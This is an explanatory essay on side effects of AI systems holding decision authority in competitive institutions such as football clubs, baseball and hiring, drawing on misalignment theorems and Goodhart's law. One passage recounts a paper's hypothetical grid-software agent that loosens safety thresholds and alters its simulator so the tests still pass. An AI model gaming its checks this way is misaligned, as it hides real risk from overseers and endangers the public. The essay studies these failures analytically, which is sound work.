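# Unintended consequences of putting a superhuman AI in charge of decisions in a competitive institution

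## What it means to give an AI authority in a competitive institution

Organisations have long used computers to inform decisions such as which footballer to take off, what price to ask for a share, whether the evidence in a court case is good enough, and which job applicants to interview. An artificial intelligence (AI) system has authority over such a decision when its choice takes effect unless a person stops it. Organisations usually give a system authority because it achieves some goal better than people do, and it may well go on to achieve that goal. But in a competitive institution, people who compete against the system, work under it or wait for its decisions change what they do in response, so the organisation can achieve its goal and also get many effects it didn't ask for.

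A competitive institution is an organised contest with rivals, written rules, unwritten norms and a public. A football league is an obvious example, but a hiring process also qualifies, because applicants compete for a post, employment law binds the firm, most candidates share some sense of how far they can polish a CV, and outsiders care whether the firm chose fairly.

The principal is the person or body that hands over the decision. The term comes from law and economics, where a principal acts through an agent. The stated goal is what the principal instructs the system to maximise, and it is nearly always narrower than what the principal cares about. A club owner who asks for wins also wants solvent accounts, healthy players and to be liked locally, but leaves these out of the instructions because a human manager would hardly need telling.

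Sometimes a goal can't be measured directly, so the principal substitutes a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, a firm that wants good employees has its software score résumés. Football is unusual because league points measure exactly what an ambitious owner wants, so a system that maximises them has no proxy problem. The system can still have a bad goal, which is a different problem but easy to confuse with a bad proxy.

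A side effect is a change that results from pursuing the stated goal but is not part of that goal. It can be welcome. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system does its job but produces a result its principal did not want.

Finally, a superhuman decision-maker is a system that scores better than the best people on the goal its principal set. The definition is deliberately narrow and doesn't imply competence at anything else. Chess programs have reliably beaten the best human players for about two decades, but that skill doesn't equip them to run a chess club.

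### Competitors and officials

An AI can hold authority as a competitor or as an official. A competitor, such as a team manager, trader or pricing agent, tries to get the best result for one party within the rules. An official, such as an umpire, judge or screener of job applications, applies the rules or criteria to everyone.

Baseball now uses a machine in the second role. Under the Automated Ball-Strike system, new to the major leagues in 2026, a human umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike. 404 Media's *You Can’t Defeat the Robots* (2026) explains that the pitcher, catcher or batter can then challenge the call by tapping their head, and the stadium scoreboard shows where the pitch went relative to that hitter's strike zone. The machine decides a call only when a player challenges it.

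The same sport has been less open to competitors using AI. Major League Baseball limited clubs' use of AI through their dugout iPads, a decision that frustrated some front-office staff whose job is innovation, according to a report in The Athletic that BallNine's *AI-nsanity* (2026) quotes.

Whether an AI acts as an official or a competitor changes what "better" means. A pitch either crossed the strike zone or it didn't, so a more accurate official is better, at least in that respect. A manager's decision has no such correct answer. It has to work against opponents who are trying to make it fail, and some ways of making it work also make the game worse for them. A competitor's side effects therefore tend to come from how it treats rivals and uses gaps in the rules, while an official's tend to come from the people it judges, who learn what it rewards. Some systems have both roles. A résumé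 screener is an official to the applicants and a competitor for the firm, which wants to hire the best of them before another firm does.

### G2OAT, a fictional football manager

In the short story *Bonum Certamen* (2025), published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Andrés Martinez imagines a competitor with almost unlimited authority. The fictional club Wickersham Town FC puts an AI system in charge of its football. The system is called G2OAT, for "Greatest Gaffer of All Time" ("gaffer" is English football slang for a manager).

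Wickersham's owner, Hugh Frederick, is an American who made a fortune from JustLaw, a company that sells AI arbitration of legal disputes. He buys the club when it is stuck in the middle of League Two, the fourth tier of English football, and sets out to remove human fallibility from coaching, as JustLaw did from the law. The analogy is weaker than he realizes, because JustLaw's AI decides disputes between other parties, while G2OAT competes against other clubs.

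JustLaw's engineers optimise G2OAT only to win. It has to achieve promotion to League One by the end of the first season and to the Championship, the second tier, a year later. Club management orders everyone to follow the system's commands without question, however odd they look. Players who quibble go to other clubs or train alone until their contracts run out. The human sporting director keeps the title but has few of the duties. Pedro, an assistant coach, runs training and relays tactics during matches. The league refuses to let players wear earpieces, so the bench signals changes with coloured flags.

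G2OAT improves the team's results. Football is harder to analyse than baseball because play doesn't stop as regularly as it does between pitches. G2OAT treats a match as a series of separate set pieces and re-plans for each one in real time, so the team may use half a dozen tactical systems in one match. It also finds cheap young players in places such as Moldova and Ecuador. Wickersham drops only six points in the closing stretch of the first season and is promoted through the play-offs. The club wins League One the next year with a month to spare. By the following Christmas it is five points clear at the top of the Championship, and one more promotion would add over £100 million a year to its revenue.

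This is superhuman management by any reading of the stated goal. But by that Christmas, much of the country despises the club for tactics that stretch every norm of the game, and the club's executives persuade Frederick to remove the system while the team is in first place.

In *Can an AI Manage the “Beautiful Game”?*, the essay that accompanies the story, the novelist Deji Bryce Olukotun treats the episode as a failure of alignment, the term AI researchers use for getting a system to act on human intentions and values. Olukotun includes among these the things people want but have trouble putting into words. This seems right about G2OAT, except that Frederick had no trouble putting "don't cheat the spirit of the game" into words, and it didn't occur to anyone at the club that a manager might need to hear it.

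Martinez decided that G2OAT would win and that people would hate it, so this fictional story is not evidence of how likely either outcome is. It does offer a cleaner example than real cases do. The goal is explicit, the measure is exact, the AI has total authority and the system never breaks down, so a bug or a bad metric can't explain what goes wrong.

### The Oakland Ballers' night with an AI manager

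On 6 September 2025 the Oakland Ballers, a Californian baseball club in the independent Pioneer League, let an AI make most of the manager's decisions for one home game against the Great Falls Voyagers. According to Ynetnews' *From moneyball to machineball*, programmers at Distillery, a Los Angeles firm, built the software in two weeks and named it Aaronalytics after the Ballers' manager, Aaron Miles. Miles sat in the dugout with a tablet and passed on the software's instructions.

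KQED's *Ballers Bring Home Oakland’s First Baseball Title Since 1989* calls the game "managed entirely by AI", which overstates the AI's role. According to Ministry of Sport's *Oakland Ballers to Make History with AI-Managed Baseball Game*, the system chose the lineup, pitching changes, pinch hitters (substitute batters) and defensive positioning, while people kept control of base-running. A preview in This Is Tucson adds that the club had already chosen the starting pitcher and that Miles expected to step in if a player needed rest or had an injury, so staff were not required to follow every AI decision.

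The box score published by the Oakland Ballers (2025) is the most reliable account of what followed. Reed Butz, the starter, pitched seven scoreless innings. James Colyer replaced him for the eighth with Oakland leading 1–0, and threw eight pitches to three batters before Connor Sullivan came in and got the last out. In the bottom of the inning, pinch runner T.J. McKenzie stole second base and later scored on an error to make it 2–0. It is unclear whether the software or Miles sent McKenzie in, since humans were supposed to keep control of base-running. In the ninth, Sullivan gave up a single and a two-run home run, and the game finished 2–2.

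The Pioneer League settles ties with a knockout round, a home-run contest between one hitter from each side. Oakland won when Cam Bufford, who had already homered in the seventh inning, beat Frank Podkul 2–1 in the knockout round. Bufford knew the format. Oakland Ballers' *Bufford KOs Colorado Springs, Ballers Take Seventh Straight Series* recounts another tie he settled the same way.

Some of the crowd booed the switch to Sullivan, but Miles, the manager, did not object. "I would have made those same moves," he said afterwards, according to Ynetnews. The only blind spot the article describes is that the software could not have known the starting catcher had woken up with a headache. Yet the article also says the program suggested replacing the catcher, which a headache would seem to support. It dates the game a day late, wrongly gives the score as 3–2 and calls Bufford, who was in the starting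 lineup, a substitute, so it is a weak source for both the quotation and the headache. Whether or not the headache story is true, the software could have acted on a headache only if somebody in the clubhouse had learned about it, for example by asking, and typed it in.

One game is too few to show whether the system was any good. The Ballers had won 73 games and lost 22, the Voyagers had won 33 and lost 62, and a team with Oakland's record wins about three games in four whoever is in charge. If Miles would have made the same moves, the trial is even weaker evidence on whether the software beats a capable human. There is no evidence that the system was superhuman in the sense defined above.

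The club had also chosen a game with low stakes, played on Fan Appreciation Day after Oakland had already secured the top seed for the play-offs. The year before, the Ballers had let supporters write the lineup for a game, which the team lost. AP's *Independent Oakland Ballers minor league club uses metrics, finds winning fan* reports that in August 2026 the club picked a supporter, Colt Rosensweig, to manage the last game of the regular season, with Miles as assistant. Rosensweig was to control the lineup, pitching changes and substitutions, but not the third-base coaching, which is nearly the same set of powers the club had given the AI.

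The Oakland trial is useful mainly for showing how the arrangement works: who holds the tablet, which decisions the AI makes, and who may overrule it. One night is too short for rivals to adapt or for staff to forget how to do their jobs. Still, a joke Miles made before the game hinted at how responsibility might shift to the AI. He told reporters "It won't be my fault" if a player was left out of the lineup, and said the player would have to take it up with the computer.

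### Unintended, unforeseen, broken, misused

An effect is unintended if it was not part of the aim, and unforeseen if nobody predicted it. A club that raises ticket prices knows that some regulars will stop coming, though it doesn't want them to, so their loss is unintended but foreseen. An effect that was unforeseen at first can also become foreseen. Frederick did not expect the country to turn on Wickersham, but the hostility was no longer a surprise once opposing crowds were singing about it, and he bore more responsibility for it from then on because he kept G2OAT on for a while.

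A side effect differs from a malfunction, in which the system fails at its task and the remedy is better engineering. When Miles tried out an AI lineup earlier in the 2025 season, for example, the AI returned the 2024 roster. A side effect also differs from misuse, in which the system works but someone uses it for a purpose that the principal or the law forbids, as when a recruiter sets a screening tool to reject everyone over fifty. A side effect occurs while the system is working, and it doesn't require anyone to break the rules. Organisations handle side effects badly in large part because there is no bug to fix and perhaps nobody to punish.

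*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the classic analysis of unintended consequences. Merton stressed that unforeseen consequences need not be undesirable, and gave five reasons why people who act with a purpose so often fail to foresee the results.

Ignorance is the plainest source of unintended consequences. People lack the relevant knowledge, often because getting it would take more time and effort than the decision seems to deserve. The second source is error, and Merton thought its most common form was assuming that whatever worked before will work again. The third is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so badly that they do not consider the others. Fourth, people may act because a basic value requires it, whatever the consequences. Merton's example,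 from Max Weber, is the ascetic Protestant whose hard work and thrift build up the wealth that eventually undermines asceticism. The last source is the self-defeating prediction. A public forecast becomes part of the situation it describes, and people respond to it. Marx predicted that workers would grow ever poorer, and Merton argued that this prediction helped to spread the labour organisations that slowed the process.

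A superhuman decision-maker should reduce ignorance and error, at least about whatever bears on its goal. Some ignorance would remain, as the catcher's headache shows, though better data would shrink it. The third source is harder to remove. Merton had in mind a person too eager for an immediate result to look further ahead. G2OAT might have been able to predict the disgust of every crowd in England, but this would have made no difference, because its objective gave that disgust no weight. Greater skill would, if anything, make matters worse, since a stronger optimiser finds more of the profitable moves that a weaker one would miss.

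Basic values become an issue again when someone tries to write them into the system, as Wickersham does with G2OAT's successor. Any official whose criteria become known, however accurate that official is, always risks making predictions that defeat themselves.

When an AI has authority, the principal has the purposes but the AI makes the choices, so an effect can be predictable to the AI and still surprise the principal. Merton was writing about people and had no reason to consider this split. He did warn that it is hard to establish which consequences an action caused, and this applies to Oakland's win. He also warned that it is hard to know what someone was after, since people tidy up their purposes in hindsight. Frederick, for example, says the aim was promotion, but he plainly also wanted to prove a point about machines.

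Merton's sources explain why a principal doesn't foresee a side effect. For deciding what to change, it is more useful to know where in the institution the side effect starts.

| Origin | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The system damages something that the stated goal leaves out | A club climbs the league and loses its good name |
| Measure | The proxy improves and the thing behind it does not | Résumé scores rise, and the new staff are no better |
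| Rules | The system finds conduct that the rules permit and the norms condemn | A team wastes time in ways no referee can punish |
| People judged | People reshape their behaviour to suit the machine | Applicants write for the software instead of the employer |
| Rivals | Opponents exploit the system, copy it or escalate | Every club buys the same tool and the advantage disappears |
| Staff | Skill, responsibility or standing drains away from the people around the system | A manager becomes a messenger |
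| Public | People reject a decision because of how the institution made it | A crowd boos a substitution that the human manager would also have made |
| Repair | The correction has side effects of its own | A system rebuilt around fair play gives away a goal |

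## Harm to whatever the stated goal leaves out

When a principal leaves something valuable out of a stated goal, the system tends to harm it rather than leave it alone, because most valuable things use up time, money or effort that could go towards the goal. At a football club, players who visit a local school for an afternoon aren't training, and a team that insists on playing attractively gives up some ugly tactics that would win matches. A system that maximises wins therefore has a reason to cancel the visit and stop insisting on attractive play, and it will keep making cuts like these as long as there are any left to make.

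Martinez writes that a local church founded Wickersham Town and that the club's motto comes from St Paul's words about fighting the good fight. G2OAT has no attachment to these traditions or to any style of play. By Christmas, when the team leads the Championship, the owner's ten-year-old son is reluctant to wear the club jacket around town because he doesn't like how the team wins.

### A model of omitted attributes

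*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works out when an incomplete goal does this kind of damage. In its model, the state of the world is a list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that the principal cares about. The total value of a state to the principal is $U(s)$. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is a cost function. Both $U$ and $C$ are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value, $b_i$.

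The principal gives the system a goal $\tilde U$ that is continuous and strictly increasing in $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$, and doesn't depend on the others. The system then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until $\tilde U$ approaches the highest value it can have. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call $\tilde U$ a proxy, but its only fault is that it leaves out some attributes. The system may measure the included ones perfectly.

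Their first theorem is about where the omitted attributes end up. If the state settles down to some limit $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every attribute } k \text{ that } \tilde U \text{ omits.}$$

Every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose that some omitted attribute $k$ ended above its floor. The system could then lower $s_k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. This would reduce $C$, which is strictly increasing, and because $C$ is also continuous, the reduction would leave room for a small increase $\delta$ in some attribute $j$ that the goal includes. The new state would be feasible and would score higher on $\tilde U$, which rises with $s_j$ and does not depend on $s_k$. So $s^*$ did not have the highest feasible score, which contradicts the assumption that the system optimises fully.

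*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) quotes an earlier, informal version of the idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables will "often" push the others to extreme values. The theorem shows that this always happens, given its assumptions.

It doesn't follow that the principal is worse off. An attribute at its floor may be tolerable, and the gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. The second theorem is about total value, and its condition uses the idea of a compact set, which here means a set that contains its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the set

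$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact for every number $u$ if and only if the following holds: for every $u$, every incomplete goal $\tilde U$ of the kind described and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that, if $b_k < B$, optimisation is "$u$-costly". This means that as the system's score converges to its highest possible value, true value ends at $u$ or below. (If the score only keeps coming back towards its highest value, true value keeps dropping to about $u$ or lower.)

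If the condition holds, then for any level of value $u$, however low, full optimisation will lead to a state worth $u$ or less, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The argument resembles the first proof. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least $u$, one has the best score on $\tilde U$. If attribute $k$ is still above its floor in that state, the system can trade a little of it for a little of attribute $j$ and get a better score. The states with the highest scores must therefore be worth less than $u$.

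Diminishing returns are enough to make the condition hold, with some technical restrictions. Value and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. The cost of an extra unit of an attribute must never shrink towards zero, and the value gained from extra resources must fall towards zero as the attribute grows.

### A football club with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

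The same arithmetic works for a football club whose owner values results, style, sportsmanship and community. Suppose that results start at 2, the other three are equal, and the club is already using all its resources. The system raises results and takes the cost equally from the other three, none of which can go below zero. If results are $r$, total value is

$$V(r) = r + \sqrt{3(100 - r^2)}.$$

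| Results | Each of the other three | Total value | Value lost elsewhere per extra unit of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 19.0 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 | No limit |

The stated goal, better results, rises at every step, and at first the owner is right to be pleased. Results were so poor to begin with that gaining a unit of them loses only about a third of a unit elsewhere. When results reach 5, each further unit loses a full unit elsewhere. At about 7.5 the club is worth the same as before the system arrived, and after that the owner would have been better off without it. Total value ends at half its peak, though somebody who followed only the league table would see steady improvement.

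The equal sharing of losses is a simplification, since G2OAT would have no reason to spread them fairly. If it took everything from community first, community would reach zero when results reached 6, and the total would be 17.3 instead of 19.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat their example as meeting the conditions of the second theorem, but a sum of squares fits the model only while no attribute is negative, because the square of a negative number grows as the number falls. With the floors at zero, the loss stops at 10 instead of growing without limit.

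Naming more attributes in the goal helps, but the total can still fall below its starting point of 19.0. Under full optimisation, it ends at 14.1 if the owner asks for the sum of results and style, and at 17.3 if the owner names three of the four attributes.

Naming all four isn't enough either, if the weights are wrong. An owner who counts results ten times as heavily as each of the others gets a total of 12.8. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, however little people value that state, there is a goal that increases with every attribute and still leads a strong optimiser there. In the paper's example, an AI running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it trades one against the other at the wrong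 rate and sacrifices satisfaction completely. The paper leaves open how likely anyone is to write such a goal.

### When an incomplete goal does little harm

The arithmetic holds only if the club starts at the limit of its resources. Real organisations waste a lot, and a system that removes waste can improve results without harming anyone. Wickersham was in the middle of League Two when G2OAT took over, and finding good young players in Moldova did not make the club less sporting.

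Some goods also support each other. Winning fills the stadium and pleases the town, and the revenue from promotion could pay for many school visits. A system that plans far enough ahead would also protect whatever it needs to win later, such as the goodwill of sponsors. (In Martinez's story, the noodle chain that bought the stadium's naming rights has begun to complain about values.) But it would protect goodwill only as far as that helps the team win, which is probably less than the owner wants. Once the waste is gone and the team has the benefits that come with winning, winning more again means giving up other goods, and a stronger optimiser reaches that point sooner.

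Neth shows that the loss depends heavily on the floors, the lowest values the attributes can take. For example, total value might be $x + y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty, neither can go below zero, and $2^x + 2^y$ can be at most 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at zero. If both began at 3, total value has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. If both began at 2, it has risen slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, even though beauty has fallen to zero. The second theorem shows that the loss would be large if the floors were low enough, but it doesn't show that they are.

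Neth also objects that compactness is too restrictive. No value function with a lower limit satisfies it, yet an incomplete goal can plainly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead considers the feasible states where true value is highest. If some omitted attribute is above its minimum in each of those states, a system that drives every omitted attribute to its minimum cannot reach any of them. This condition suits football better, because there is a limit to how badly a club can do. The conclusion is weaker, though, because a club can miss the best outcome and still end up better off than it began.

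An imperfect goal is safe if it is nearly right about everything the system could do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a simple bound. Let $G_S(\pi)$ be the score of a policy $\pi$ on the stated goal and $G_H(\pi)$ its true value on the same scale. If

$$|G_S(\pi) - G_H(\pi)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every available policy } \pi,$$

then the policy with the highest score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. At worst, the chosen policy scores $\varepsilon$ too high and the best policy scores $\varepsilon$ too low.

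A stated goal that seems only slightly wrong in the cases people have tested may be much more wrong for the policies that optimisation finds. For example, wins may be a fair guide to how well a human manager serves a club, because human managers mostly share the habits that the goal leaves out, but they may be a poor guide for an AI manager that has none of those habits.

An AI's goal can have a small average error and still lead to serious harm. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an AI controls two switches, so there are four possible settings. The AI's goal matches human preferences exactly for three of them but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so a capable optimiser chooses that setting.

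Both theorems also assume that the system optimises as far as possible, which people rarely do. A manager told to win gets tired, overlooks most of the options and has to keep living in the town. More importantly, the manager already cares about many of the things the owner forgot to mention. In the football example, a manager who raised results from 2 to 5 and then retired would have been a great success.

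Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for small changes. Pursuing an incomplete goal raises total value near the starting point if the goal includes the attributes on which extra resources currently do the most good, and if the system gives up other attributes only to improve those. They also show that the harm disappears if the system must leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. The club in the example is already using all its resources, so under that restriction it could not improve its results at all.

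### Why employers keep incentives weak

Economists found the same problem when they studied pay. In the standard theory, an employer who can measure a worker's output well should usually reward it, but many firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this with a model in which the worker has more than one task.

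Their main illustration is a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate $\alpha$ for measured performance. As long as the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

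Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. The terms $C_{11}$, $C_{12}$ and $C_{22}$ are second derivatives of the teacher's private cost of effort, $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in the test. A noisy measure and a worker who dislikes risk are the usual reasons for a small bonus, and the denominator reflects both.

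The term $C_{12}$ in the numerator is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. The employer should then subtract the lost thinking skills from the benefit of better basic skills, and the best bonus may even be negative. If the tasks support each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should raise the bonus, because rewarding basic skills helps with both. How strongly an employer should reward the measured good therefore depends on whether the goods trade off, which the football arithmetic assumed.

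In some cases it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without them. The builder is willing to put in a certain amount of effort without a bonus and doesn't mind how that effort is divided between speed and the other two. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all of it into speed, so the best contract is a fixed fee, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk.

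The theory fits some patterns in business, though other explanations are possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, whereas managers of company-owned branches typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee shares in the branch's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, while a salaried manager with a large bonus for this month's sales might have no such reason.

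Weak incentives are harder to arrange for an AI. A smaller bonus changes how a person works because they weigh it against the effort required, and people on a fixed wage still do a reasonable job. But if the engineers cut G2OAT's reward for every result to a tenth of its value, the same tactics would still score highest, and if they cut it to zero, G2OAT would have no basis for choosing between tactics.

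Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. A club could partly follow this advice by assigning tactics to the AI and community work to people. But it could not assign sportsmanship to a separate department, because sportsmanship is part of how the team plays.

### Catastrophe through competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how bad the result can get when an extremely capable system pursues a "consequentialist" goal, meaning one that scores only outcomes. "Win promotion" is such a goal, whereas "do what a good human manager would do" scores the actions themselves.

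Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best average result from a policy that contains no information about the world or about what the designer wants. One example is an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best average result when a highly capable agent knows the world well but pursues a goal that contains no information about what the designer wants. They expect $\bar V$ to be far lower than $V_0$, because such an agent could rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two.

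Their main theorem gives the least information that a goal must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the stated goal $\hat r$ contains about the designer's true preferences $r^*$. On the right, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here they are the distributions of two biased coins, one that comes up heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and one with probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true value when the agent pursues the uninformed goal. The divergence grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried,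 averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest of these chances.

The factor $1/p$ is there because the designer doesn't know in advance what will be possible. Any single good outcome the designer describes will probably be out of reach, so the designer in effect needs a list of about $1/p$ good outcomes, which the agent can work down until it finds one it can achieve.

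The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the goal in advance, and that the agent knows its environment and optimises fully. It also assumes that what is achievable is independent of what the designer values, and that the values of different outcomes are independent of each other. Under these conditions, if a goal contains less information than the bound requires, the average result is catastrophic.

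How demanding this is depends heavily on the numbers. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the goal needs about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many organisations' staff handbooks. Marklund and colleagues consider more extreme cases, suggesting that describing one outcome for a company's software might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

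The assumption that outcomes have independent values is also strong, because it means an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about another that is almost identical. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with equal values within each group and independent values between groups, and argue that the requirement can remain just as large. Human values seem to generalise beyond such groups. For example, a manager who learns that supporters hate time-wasting can guess what they would think of a faked injury.

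Their practical example is an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it is unlikely to get a change accepted, let alone do serious damage. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. It scores very well on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up. Only a competent agent could do this. Its designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but they could not list every trick in advance.

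Marklund and colleagues also prove that less capability can be better, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". Instead of letting the agent pick the policy with the highest score, they have it choose a probability distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{expected score on } \hat r) \;-\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0).$$

The distribution $P_0$ is a harmless default, spread evenly over the best policies available to someone with no information. The second term penalises the agent for moving away from $P_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the pressure to optimise. If the designer can supply any positive number of bits, some goal and some positive $\lambda$ give an average result better than $V_0$. This requires only that the default policies sometimes differ in how good they really are, so that even a little information helps to choose between them.

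Unlike shrinking an AI's reward with nothing to set against it, this does weaken the AI's incentives. Developers already use versions of it when they penalise a language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour or stop training early. In the football example, it would mean holding G2OAT at results of 5, where the club is worth most.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable goal and level of pressure exist, but it does not show how to find them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation turns harmful. A cautious principal can still stop early, but gives up whatever the system would have gained by going a little further.

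A badly run football club is much less serious than the disasters Marklund and colleagues have in mind. Their definition is broad enough to include one, since a designer may set the threshold as high as $V_0$. If a club is worth 19 without AI, a fall to 10 could count as catastrophic. But the theorem's conditions fit a club poorly. G2OAT picks teams, plans training and sends tactical instructions within a fixed list of matches, and an owner could say in advance how he feels about most of the likely results. Other people also limit the damage in ways the owner doesn't have to think of. Referees can send players off, players can leave, and Frederick can sack G2OAT. An electricity company, by contrast, may not find out what its software agent has given up until the power fails.

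## When a measure stops tracking the goal behind it

A principal can ask for the right thing and still not get it, because the system has to pursue it through a measure. This differs from the omitted-attribute model, where the goal itself was incomplete. A firm that wants good employees has a complete goal, but its screening software maximises a score that has only correlated with good work in the past. Once the software chooses people by that score, the score may no longer correlate with good work.

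The remedies also differ. An owner who forgot to mention the community has to change the goal, while one whose scouting software overrates fast players already has the right goal and needs to find a better measure or rely less on the current one.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) pairs it with a law from the American psychologist Donald Campbell. Campbell wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

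Goodhart's wording covers any correlation, which may break whether or not anyone cheats. Campbell was writing about people, and he also claimed that the activity being measured gets worse. If a school rewards exam results, the results become less informative, and the teaching may suffer too.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version leaves out Goodhart's "tend to", which matters because many measures stay useful for years after someone starts rewarding them.

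### Why the highest score disappoints

Garrabrant, in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, separated four mechanisms behind these failures, and the paper with Manheim developed them: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In regressional Goodhart, the simplest kind, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that inflate it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but it is only part of ability, so the tallest player available is usually not the best.

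Suppose a scouting score $M$ is a player's true value $G$ plus noise $\varepsilon$. If $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed, with averages of zero and variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, then the expected true value of a player who scores $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m.$$

When worth and noise have equal variances, a player's expected worth is half their score, so a player who scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the other 2 points are luck. The noise averages zero over all players, but not over those who scored 4, because players with high noise are more likely to reach that score.

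A wider search makes the gap bigger. The table gives averages when both variances are 1.

| Players searched | Top score | True value of the top scorer | True value of the best player available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The top scorer in a larger group tends to be both better and luckier. An AI scout that rates 10,000 players picks one with a score of 5.4 and a true value of 2.7, so the score is 2.7 points too high. A human scout who watches ten players overestimates the pick by only 1.1 points. The AI is still a much better scout, and its larger overestimate does harm only if the club takes the score at face value, for instance by basing the transfer fee on it.

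*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The club multiplies each score by the fraction above. When every score is equally noisy, the correction changes what the club expects but not whom it picks. When some scores are noisier than others, it can also change the pick. A player who scores 3 over a full season, with a noise variance of 0.25, has an expected value of 2.4, while one who scores 4 over a few matches, with a noise variance of 1, has an expected value of only 2. But no correction removes the noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that an inexact measure always diverges from the goal at the top end.

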